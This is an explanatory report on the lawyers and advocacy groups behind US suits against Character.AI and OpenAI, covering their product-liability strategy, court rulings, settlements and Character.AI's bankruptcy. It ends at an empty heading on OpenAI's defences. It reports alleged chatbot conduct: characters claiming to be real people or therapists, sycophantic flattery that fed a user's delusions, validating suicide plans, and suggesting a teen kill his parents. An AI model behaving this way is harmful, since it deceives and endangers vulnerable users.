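# The plaintiffs' lawyers and advocates behind companion chatbot harm litigation

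## Who are these lawyers and advocates, and what strategy did they bring from social media cases?

A companion chatbot is a program people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Character.AI, Replika and Nomi are among the best known. Since October 2024, American families who blame chatbots for suicides and other harm have sued the makers of these programs and, later, OpenAI, which makes the general-purpose chatbot ChatGPT. Two legal organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, brought the first US wrongful death suit against a chatbot company. Two nonprofits, the Center for Humane Technology and Common Sense Media, have made similar arguments in public.

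The lawyers took their approach from suits against Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, where plaintiffs' firms had already used it for several years. Those older suits have gone further than the chatbot cases. One has produced a jury verdict, and others have ended in settlements.

### The four organisations

Matthew Bergman founded the Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), a private law firm, in 2021. Like most American injury firms, it works on contingency, so clients pay nothing up front and the firm takes a share of any settlement or award. The firm says it aims to change how companies weigh safety against profit by using product liability law, which holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. Bergman has practised product liability and mass tort law, in which many people sue separately over the same product, for more than 30 years, and for much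 of that time he represented people with asbestos disease. Asbestos lawyers won by finding documents in which manufacturers discussed the danger and by bringing more claims than the industry could comfortably fight one at a time, and lawyers in the social media cases have used both tactics.

Meetali Jain, a civil and human rights lawyer, founded Tech Justice Law, which appears in earlier filings as the Tech Justice Law Project. The nonprofit is funded by grants and donations and practises strategic litigation, meaning that it picks cases partly for the legal rule they might establish. *Ensuring AI Safety*, a statement of its programme, starts from the premise that conduct which would be illegal for a person should not become immune because software carries it out. Jain's background shows most in the organisation's position on free speech, which it calls a cornerstone of democracy while arguing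 that automated persuasion can undermine freedom of thought. The organisation also lobbies regulators, and in October 2026 it urged the US Food and Drug Administration to regulate health chatbots as medical devices.

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) is a nonprofit that campaigns against products whose makers profit from holding people's attention. It depends on donations and foundation grants. Its best-known founder is Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. CHT was an expert consultant to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

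James Steyer founded and leads Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that parents know mostly for its age ratings of films, games and apps. It also lobbies for child-safety laws. Much of its funding comes from donations and grants, and some comes from partnerships with companies. In 2025 it tested companion chatbots, separately from the lawsuits, and concluded that no one under 18 should use them.

### The legal ideas

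An injured person can sue a manufacturer for negligence or under strict liability. Negligence requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the company must pay if a defect in its product caused the injury, even if it took reasonable care.

A design defect is a flaw in a product's design, so every unit has it. A space heater designed without a cut-off switch has a design defect, while a badly soldered wire in a single heater is a manufacturing fault. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users.

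Online companies have two defences that heater makers lack. Section 230, a 1996 statute, generally protects online services from liability for content that others supply. A website is therefore usually not liable for a user's libellous comment, though a newspaper can be liable for a libellous letter it prints. The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and a court's award of damages counts as government action. Platforms argue that posts, and their own choices in arranging them, are speech.

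Suppose a 13-year-old is awake at two in the morning and sees a stranger's post praising extreme diets. Her parents could sue because the platform showed the post or failed to remove it. Section 230 defeats that claim because a stranger wrote the post and the parents are challenging a decision about publishing it. They could instead sue over the endless feed that kept her scrolling at that hour. The company's own engineers chose that feature, and it works the same way whatever the posts say.

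Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California cases, accepts this distinction. Her September 2025 ruling in the Los Angeles County Superior Court, *Social Media Cases* (2025), allows liability where a platform's negligent design or operation was a substantial factor in the injury, but plaintiffs cannot recover for harm caused by the posts themselves. The platforms argued that every injury ultimately depends on content, because without posts there would be nothing to scroll through. Kuhl rejected this argument, holding that a claim survives even if other people's content was a necessary link in the causal chain, as long as the plaintiff does not blame the company for hosting that content or failing to remove it.

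The idea predates most of these suits. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let parents whose sons had died in a speeding car sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Their claim concerned the filter itself and didn't depend on the content of anyone's messages.

Judges disagree about which design claims can proceed. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, went through the alleged defects one by one and allowed claims about age verification and parental controls. The endless feed, the stock example of harmful design, can support a design claim before Kuhl, but Gonzalez Rogers barred that claim because giving the feed an end would mean publishing less of what other people had posted. Federal plaintiffs could still argue that the companies should have warned about the feed.

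### The strategy, step by step

The complaints target the companies' own choices. *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026), a survey by lawyers at BakerHostetler, lists those at issue in the federal social media cases: endless feeds, algorithms that decide what comes first, push notifications and rewards, missing age checks and parental controls, and default settings that allegedly encouraged compulsive use.

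Next the lawyers argue that the app is a product, because strict liability applies only to products. The platforms objected that they run a service. According to Ulmer and colleagues, the federal court considered each feature separately rather than ruling on software as a whole, asking whether the feature works like a component or safety mechanism of an ordinary product. A federal judge in Florida later applied the same reasoning to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Kuhl, however, dismissed the strict liability claims in October 2023 and let the plaintiffs continue in ordinary negligence, which does not require a product.

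The complaint also sets out what the company allegedly knew. Such knowledge supports the failure-to-warn claim and can justify punitive damages, which a jury adds to punish bad conduct. Much of this material about Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, first came from the press. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) describes 2021 *Wall Street Journal* reports, which found that the company knew Instagram could damage teenagers' mental health and body image.

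Plaintiffs' firms also filed thousands of suits, and the courts gathered most of them before two judges. Judge Kuhl oversees the California state cases in a coordinated proceeding (JCCP), which places similar cases from several counties before one judge. Judge Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal equivalent. As a result, one ruling on Section 230 or one set of document requests serves hundreds of families.

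Those demands are the plaintiffs' main goal in the early stages. A defendant usually begins with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case on the ground that the alleged facts, even if true, don't support a legal claim. If the motion fails, the company has to hand over internal research and emails, and its executives have to answer questions under oath. The judge and the parties then select a few cases, called bellwethers, to try first. The results help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

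Ulmer and colleagues point out that this process can hurt a company even if it is right about the law. The company may eventually win, but only after paying for years of document production, getting bad press and facing pressure to settle because verdicts are so hard to predict. So a settlement in these cases shows that the company preferred paying to a public trial, but it is poor evidence that the allegations were true.

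### What courts have decided

Before the first trial, the platforms raised their most serious factual objection, that distress has many causes. They asked Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on whether social media can cause this kind of harm. They argued that the experts had not separated the effects of design from those of content and had ignored other explanations for the studies' findings.

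Kuhl answered that such an expert only has to show that a product can cause a type of harm in some population. The jury decides whether it harmed a particular plaintiff, with help from witnesses who know that person's history. She compared this to a worker who sues over a wrongful dismissal and says it left her depressed, but who was also going through a divorce at the time. She said juries regularly sort out such competing causes, though she conceded that separating design from content might not be easy.

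Many of the studies found a link between social media use and poor mental health regardless of what the minors were looking at. Kuhl took this to suggest that design was responsible, which is less convincing, because a study that does not track content cannot show whether content or design did the damage. But she did not have to settle that question. California judges exclude expert opinion only when it is clearly unreliable, and they leave live scientific disputes to the jury. She did bar one expert, Gary Goldfield, from testifying that the companies knew or should have known that children were especially vulnerable.

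*KGM v. Meta* was the first bellwether case to reach a jury. The plaintiff, a young woman, argued that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms to be addictive, especially for the young. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn users (Smith, *Legal expert calls verdict in social media addiction trial a promising development*, 2026). The jury awarded $6 million, made up of $3 million in compensation and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). The sum is trivial for Meta, whose 2025 revenue was $201 billion, but the verdict matters because other cases are still waiting. Because the jury decided on negligence,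 the verdict leaves open whether an app is a product.

SMVLC can claim part of the credit. It names the plaintiff as its client, but another firm took a leading role in court. The Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* identifies Rachel Lanier as co-leader of the trial team. The lead lawyers in the federal proceeding, Lexi Hazam of Lieff Cabraser and Previn Warren of Motley Rice, also came from outside SMVLC.

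The verdict is not final. A California judge refused in June to overturn it (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies had appealed by mid-July (KSTE, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The appeal appears to be pending.

No second Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict. Kitson (2026) describes the next cases in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*. A plaintiff known as R.K.C. had a trial date in August, but settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, then dropped the claims against Meta without receiving any payment from it. Two more plaintiffs, K.D.B. and S.J., alleged that addictive design had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. All four companies settled with them. Snap was the last to settle, on 2 November, during jury selection. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive,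 had been expected to testify.

A California appeals court has also limited who can use this strategy. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reported that in November 2026 the court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts. Those claims are separate from the children's own.

In the federal cases, Meta tried to have Section 230 decided on appeal before any trial. The Ninth Circuit dismissed that appeal on 10 August 2026 in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026) wrote that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit" (text from FindLaw). A company can therefore use it to avoid paying, but cannot demand an early appeal by arguing that it should never have had to stand trial. About 2,400 suits went forward as a result, according to *The court refused the one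 question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026). The panel did not decide whether Gonzalez Rogers had drawn the line between design and content correctly.

In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Sophia Cope (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the ruling will make it harder for both small and large services to end suits over users' speech early, leaving them in long and costly litigation even where Section 230 protects them. EPIC, a privacy group, explains the court's side by saying that American procedure strongly prefers a single appeal at the end of a case, because parties could otherwise prolong it by appealing every decision. Cope's worry is fair for a small forum with a small budget but carries less weight for Meta.

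The largest sum so far came from a suit that state attorneys general, not SMVLC, brought against Meta in 2023. The trial before Gonzalez Rogers began on 18 August 2026. Eight days later the parties announced a settlement worth up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* reported that about $5 billion of that depends on whether rival companies adopt comparable protections.

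The terms resemble the list of features in the families' complaints. Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to six in the morning, and only a parent could lift either. Meta would stop showing them like counts, silence notifications during school hours, check ages more strictly and accept an independent auditor. But the states' legal claims differed from the families'. The states sued under children's privacy, false advertising and unfair competition laws, so the settlement sets no precedent on product liability. It still needed court approval when the states announced it.

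## How did they argue that a companion chatbot is a defective product, and what came of it?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024, about ten months after he began using Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024. SMVLC and Tech Justice Law represented her, and CHT advised them. The court issued one important ruling, in May 2025, and the parties later settled on confidential terms before a jury heard the case.

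### The complaint

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, celebrities and figures from fiction. Users can also create their own by entering a name and description. Sewell mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that Sewell became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew to his bedroom, left his school basketball team and exchanged romantic and sexual messages with the characters. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and thought social media was causing his problems.

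Garcia sued the app's operator, Character Technologies, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as well as Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024) included strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn, along with claims for negligence, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also claimed negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety law as carelessness in itself. The laws she cited prohibit sexual abuse and solicitation of minors.

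Much of the argument came from the social media cases. Garcia alleged that the company had built the app to hold minors' attention, marketed it to children and failed to check users' ages. Her lawyers added that a safer design was feasible at little or no extra cost, which matters because a design defect claim is much stronger when the maker had a practical alternative.

The biggest difference between Character.AI and social media is that the company's own model writes the replies. Section 230 usually protects Instagram from suits over strangers' posts, but Garcia's lawyers stated in the complaint that Character.AI "is not a social media product" and that the company itself provides the content, which would put it outside Section 230. Custom characters complicate this a little, because users supply the names and descriptions, but Garcia alleged that the company's programming and training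 data mostly determine what the characters say. The judge did not discuss Section 230 in her ruling, so the argument remains untested in this case.

Avoiding Section 230 this way creates another problem, because a company that produces the words can argue that the First Amendment protects them as speech. Product liability claims over words are also difficult, since courts generally refuse to treat ideas and expressions as products. So the lawyers still had to focus on the app's design, even though the most disturbing parts of their complaint were things the chatbot had written.

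They also treated the characters' human manner as a defect. They alleged that characters stutter, write "Uhm", show the moving dots of someone typing and often insist, when asked, that they are real people. Some characters presented themselves as licensed therapists. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also criticised the chatbots' memory, which she said "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Parents had long worried about strangers approaching children on social media, but Jain argued that here "the platform itself is the predator" in Tech Justice Law Project's press release about the filing, *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot’s Predatory, Deceptive Practices*.

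Garcia sued Google because of its history with Shazeer and De Freitas, the founders of Character Technologies. They had developed chatbot technology at Google, which declined to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with computing power, and in August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire both men. Garcia's lawyers alleged that Google had contributed enough money, staff and technology to count as a "co-creator" of the app. Suing Google also made practical sense because Google could pay a large judgment, while Character Technologies was bankrupt within two years.

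### What Judge Conway decided

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. Her *Order* (2025), signed on 20 May, let most of it continue. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she took Garcia's allegations as true and made no findings about what had happened to Sewell.

| Claim | Result | Conway's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
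| Strict liability for design | Survived, with a limit | The app is a product only for claims about defects in the app itself |
| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers |
| Negligence | Survived | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Negligence per se | Survived | Neither side properly argued whether the messages amounted to simulated sexual activity under Florida law |
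| Deceptive trade practices | Survived | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people, and Sewell allegedly believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived | Sewell gave the company fees and personal data, possibly for too little in return |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact, and the alleged conduct was not aimed at Garcia |

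Conway removed Alphabet from the case at Garcia's request. Conway also let the founders argue again after 90 days that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

Google remained a defendant on two grounds. The first was that a company that supplies a defective component can be liable for the harm the finished product causes. Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and provided computing power without which the app could not exist. Conway wrote that it would not be enough for Character.AI to have used technology similar to what Google had made public. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of it. To support that claim, Garcia relied on research by Google employees into the dangers of such models.

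That second claim might have failed once the evidence was examined. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that Google or Character Technologies may have addressed those early concerns before the app reached Sewell. Conway could not consider that possibility at this stage.

Conway held that Character.AI is a product only where a claim concerns flaws in the app itself, not the ideas or expressions it conveys. Florida law's standard examples of products are physical things such as a car, a water heater and a chair, and other courts had refused to treat the ideas in video games or *Dungeons & Dragons* books as products. Conway took the same approach as a Florida trial court that had treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit claiming that it distracted a driver, because that claim concerned the app and not any idea expressed in it.

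Garcia alleged that the app did not verify ages. Conway listed this among the design choices, and the sign-up process is the same whatever the characters later write, so a strict liability claim can rest on it. Garcia would still have had to prove that the missing check contributed to her son's death. That could have been difficult because the app was rated 12 and over at the time and Sewell was 14. An age check would have helped only if the company had also kept 14-year-olds out or given them a safer version.

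In his last exchange with a character, Sewell wrote that he would come home to her, and the reply urged him to do so. Conway cited this exchange as an example of content, so a strict liability claim that treated those words as the defect would fall outside her holding. But she also wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A jury could therefore probably have heard about the reply when lawyers explained how a design defect led to harm.

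Almost any harmful message is possible only because of some design choice, so under this reasoning a lenient court could let plaintiffs recast every complaint about content as one about design. Goldman argues that the distinction is illusory, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point about the human mannerisms, which Conway counted as design. A character's claim to be a real person is a design choice if the company built the model to behave that way, but it is also content. His criticism is weaker for age checks, which work the same way whatever anyone writes.

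Goldman also argues that the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring online age checks, so an app without them cannot be defective. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. Garcia's complaint also alleged sexual material, but the decision did not settle whether a state can require age checks for chatbots generally.

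Many accounts left out the limit on Conway's holding. She did not hold that chatbots in general are products, or that everything Character.AI writes is part of one. One article was headlined *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, had a similarly broad title, although its text quoted the limit. Conway's ruling also does not bind other judges.

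### The free speech dispute

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the entire case. They relied on users' right to receive speech instead of the company's right to speak. Goldman suggests that this let the company avoid calling itself the publisher of the chatbot's words, a position that could hurt it in a defamation suit.

Garcia's lawyers replied that the company could not assert its users' rights and that the chatbot's output was not speech, because no person intended to express anything by it. Conway rejected the first argument, citing a case in which the Supreme Court let a beer seller assert its customers' rights. On the second, she agreed with the defendants that the intent test comes from cases about conduct, such as flag burning, but held that ordinary speech must also be expressive.

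The defendants had compared chatbot characters to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway wanted them to explain what made the two alike. She also cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a content decision still reflects a human choice when a platform leaves it to an AI. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, but she left room for the defendants to make the argument again with more evidence.

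The plaintiffs' lawyers have overstated this victory. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* states that Judge Conway found that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. The lawyers argued this, but Conway did not adopt it as her holding.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that defendants have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal, and several free speech groups supported the request, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE argued that assembling words into intelligible messages is "the essence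 of speech", whatever technology produces them. Goldman makes much the same argument, and says the real uncertainty is over who the speaker is.

This objection is a serious problem for the plaintiffs' theory, because if chatbot output is not speech, a state could forbid chatbots to discuss a political subject without having to justify itself under the First Amendment. Users would lose access to information, whether or not the software had any intent. But a ruling that the output is speech would not necessarily have ended Garcia's case. Courts award damages for some speech, including fraud and defamation, and her complaint about missing age checks did not depend on what the characters wrote. The parties settled before an appeals court could resolve the question.

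### Other families and the age restriction

The same lawyers had already filed a second suit, in Texas, on 9 December 2024. The *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) concerned a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old child. According to Tech Policy Press's summary, the suit alleged that the chatbot convinced the boy that his parents' screen-time limits were child abuse and suggested that killing his parents might be a reasonable response. Conway's distinction would have been a problem for this family, since the allegation is mostly about what the chatbot wrote, but the Texas court never ruled on it.

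Families filed three more federal suits on 15 and 16 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). In one of them, a Colorado couple blamed the app for the suicide of their 13-year-old.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* said this barred minors from the platform, but teenagers could keep their accounts and use other features. Garcia said the change came "too late".

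Jain was not satisfied either. She said the company had not explained how it would verify ages, or considered how suddenly losing access might affect teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on the characters. She also objected that the design features behind that dependence would remain, including for adults. That objection fits the theory of the lawsuits, because if the characters' human manner is a defect, an age limit protects some users without removing the defect.

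### The settlement

On 7 January 2026 the parties told Conway that they had agreed to settle in principle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that she dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or ask her to reopen it. The deal included Google and the founders. Legal Newsline reported that by 13 January SMVLC had settled all its claims against them and Character.AI over harm to children. The social media companies were then weeks from trial, and Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasted their decision to fight with Character.AI's decision to settle.

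*Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) reports that SMVLC and Character.AI issued a joint statement about the agreement. This was quite a change in tone. When Garcia sued, Bergman had called the app "dangerous and deceptively designed", and only about ten weeks before the settlement, Jain had criticised its main safety reform as inadequate. Joint statements are common in settlements, so this one is weak evidence that SMVLC had changed its mind about the app.

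The final paperwork took nine more months. Moen's survey of court dockets, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), describes a "global settlement" with numerous claimants, which a California probate court approved in July 2026. A referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October. Garcia's side dismissed her case with prejudice on 15 October, so she cannot bring the same claims again, and the Texas case ended the same way on 21 October. Moen also lists the Colorado couple's case and one from New York as dismissed that month.

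The settlement terms do not appear on the court docket. Settling spared the families a trial about their children's deaths, years of appeals and the risk of losing on the free speech question. The timing also mattered, because anyone still suing Character Technologies in October 2026 would have been suing a bankrupt company.

But secrecy makes the settlement much less useful to anyone else. Other families cannot tell what a similar claim is worth, and the public cannot tell how much Google paid, if anything, or whether the company promised to change the app. The families also gave up the chance to present the company's internal documents at a public trial. For SMVLC, which takes a share of what its clients recover, a good payment can justify these drawbacks. Tech Justice Law gave up more, because it chooses cases partly to establish legal rules, and no appeals court ruled on any in this case.

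### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, one day after the referee approved the settlements. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The lawsuits were therefore probably part of the cause, but state and foreign regulators were also investigating the company, and it had lost its founders to Google two years earlier.

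The company held an auction in early December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for the app, brand and AI models, at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for certain assets, including a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

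Little is publicly known about the main buyer, which Dent (2026) called a mystery company in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The buyer plans to keep the app running and will receive users' accounts and chat histories, except those of anyone under 18. State regulators have objected to the sale, and the bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

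The outcome matters particularly to families who have not yet sued. Character Technologies wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, a family whose child was harmed under the old owner would generally have to seek money from what remains of Character Technologies, or from Google, not from the app's new owner.

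## How did the lawyers extend the strategy to ChatGPT, and what is disputed there?

On 26 August 2025, ten months after Garcia filed her suit, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. This was the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Adam had been using ChatGPT, a general assistant that people also use for homework, recipes and office work, rather than talking to a fictional character.

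The design argument is harder to make against ChatGPT. Garcia could ask why an app built for pretend relationships was open to children at all. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom come to no harm, so the lawyers have to show that particular features made a useful product unreasonably dangerous.

### The Raine case

Adam died on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to Edelson (2026), the firm that represents his parents. A family friend suggested a lawsuit and put the Raines in touch with Jain, whose work on Character.AI was by then well known. Tech Justice Law prepared the case over the summer and filed it jointly with Edelson PC, a Chicago firm that had spent two decades bringing privacy class actions against technology companies. CHT provided technical support. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP in the News* collects press accounts of how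 the case began.

The Raines allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework help, then began confiding in it, and that it eventually discussed suicide methods with him and validated his plans. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The larger number has had more attention but is weaker evidence, because it would include any messages urging Adam to call a suicide hotline. The flags are more useful to the family because they suggest that OpenAI's software had detected the danger while the conversations continued.

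The Raines also allege in their complaint that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to 13 May 2024 to get ahead of a Google announcement, which cut months of planned safety testing to a week. Edelson adds that OpenAI had just dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. If true, that looks bad, but a flat refusal can also leave a distressed person without help, so how bad it was depends largely on what OpenAI replaced the rule with.

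Tech Justice Law had left the case by mid-November 2025 and did not explain why in its court papers. The two sides now describe the case's origins differently. Tech Justice Law and SMVLC told a court that the Raine suit "built in large part on the Character.AI case findings and claims". Edelson writes on its website that "the playbook didn't exist. So we wrote it", and does not mention its former partner. Edelson's version is hard to accept because Garcia's lawyers had used much the same theory ten months earlier. However, the firm has since applied the theory to new kinds of cases, including a murder and a school shooting.

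### The seven suits of November 2025

SMVLC and Tech Justice Law filed seven more suits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025, one of them with the Lanier Law Firm. Fortune (2025) reported that they acted for six adults and one teenager, and that four of the seven had died by suicide. Eight days later the lawyers petitioned to have these suits and the Raines' suit heard by one judge. Their petition, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), summarises all eight suits.

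| Person | Age | Alleged harm | Criminal law cited to prove negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | Death | None |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death | Aiding suicide |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death | Aiding suicide, manslaughter |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Death | Aiding suicide |
| Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | Death | Aiding suicide |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions, suicidal thoughts | None |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions, suicidal thoughts | None |
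| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions | None |

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) calls the petition "a partisan presentation", and the lawyers made several mistakes in it. They dated the Raine suit to 2026 in one place, gave Enneking's age as 32 in another, and listed wrongful death claims for Madden and Irwin, who are alive. They also attributed all five deaths to the same sequence of "AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death", although press accounts of the Raine complaint describe dependency, not delusions. The lawyers were trying to persuade a court that the cases belonged together, so they had a reason to play down the differences.

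All eight cases concern GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. The lawyers identify five features that allegedly fostered psychological dependency:

- a persistent memory that stored intimate details about the user
- a human-like manner that conveyed empathy
- sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with users and flatter them
- pressure to keep the conversation going
- constant availability, which let the chatbot take the place of other people

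Irwin's case shows how sycophancy might do damage. Irwin, a cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, came to believe he had discovered how to bend time. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026), Jain said that Irwin repeatedly doubted this, and that ChatGPT assured him he had surpassed Galileo, Turing and Einstein. He was later held several times in medical and psychiatric facilities. If the transcripts confirm Jain's account, a less flattering model might have left his doubts in place. Constant availability is the weakest item on the list, since every website is available at all hours, and it probably matters only in combination with the others.

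Most of these plaintiffs are adults, so the lawyers can't argue that a missing age check harmed them. That was one of their best arguments, and it fitted Judge Conway's distinction between design and content well. The adult cases depend instead on how the model responds to users, where design and content are hardest to separate.

Like Garcia, four of the families also plead negligence per se, which uses the breach of a safety law as proof of negligence. The law must be meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the breach must have caused that harm. These families cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblins also cite the law against manslaughter.

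If a court accepts the argument, the families no longer have to show separately what a careful AI company would have done. But it is difficult to say that software acts "deliberately", so the families would probably need to show that people at OpenAI did. Releasing a model with poor safeguards is quite different from intending to help a particular person die. The argument also conflicts somewhat with Garcia's position on free speech, because her lawyers argued that no human intention lay behind a chatbot's words.

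### One judge for all the cases

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition after a hearing on 30 January 2026. More families had sued by then, so his order of 3 February covered 12 cases. It paused them all until a permanent judge took over. The coordinated proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431.

OpenAI supported coordination, but other plaintiffs, the Raines and First County Bank, opposed it. The bank is the executor for Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT validated his paranoid beliefs about her. Edelson represents both the Raines and the bank, and the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) attributed the objections to a single plaintiffs' lawyer.

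Murphy did not record their reasons in his order, but coordination had clear disadvantages for them. The Raines had sued first, and the pause stopped their case along with the newest ones. Edelson would also have to share control with other firms, including the one it had just parted from. OpenAI had already asked for a pause, and coordination spared it from answering the same document demands and questioning in several courts. The petitioners also told the court that mass cases rarely settle until one judge is in charge of them.

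Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. In August 2026 he approved a leadership team that the plaintiffs' lawyers jointly proposed, made up of four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Rachel Lanier, from the *KGM v. Meta* trial team, is one of the co-lead counsel. Schulman warned the lawyers to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they did not. The Lanier Law Firm counted 19 suits when it announced her appointment. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

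Schulman does not appear to have set a trial date or ruled on whether the claims are legally sound. A federal judge may do so first, because a California coordinated proceeding cannot include federal cases. Soelberg's own estate has sued OpenAI in federal court through a different firm, Hagens Berman. OpenAI failed to halt that suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

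### OpenAI's defences

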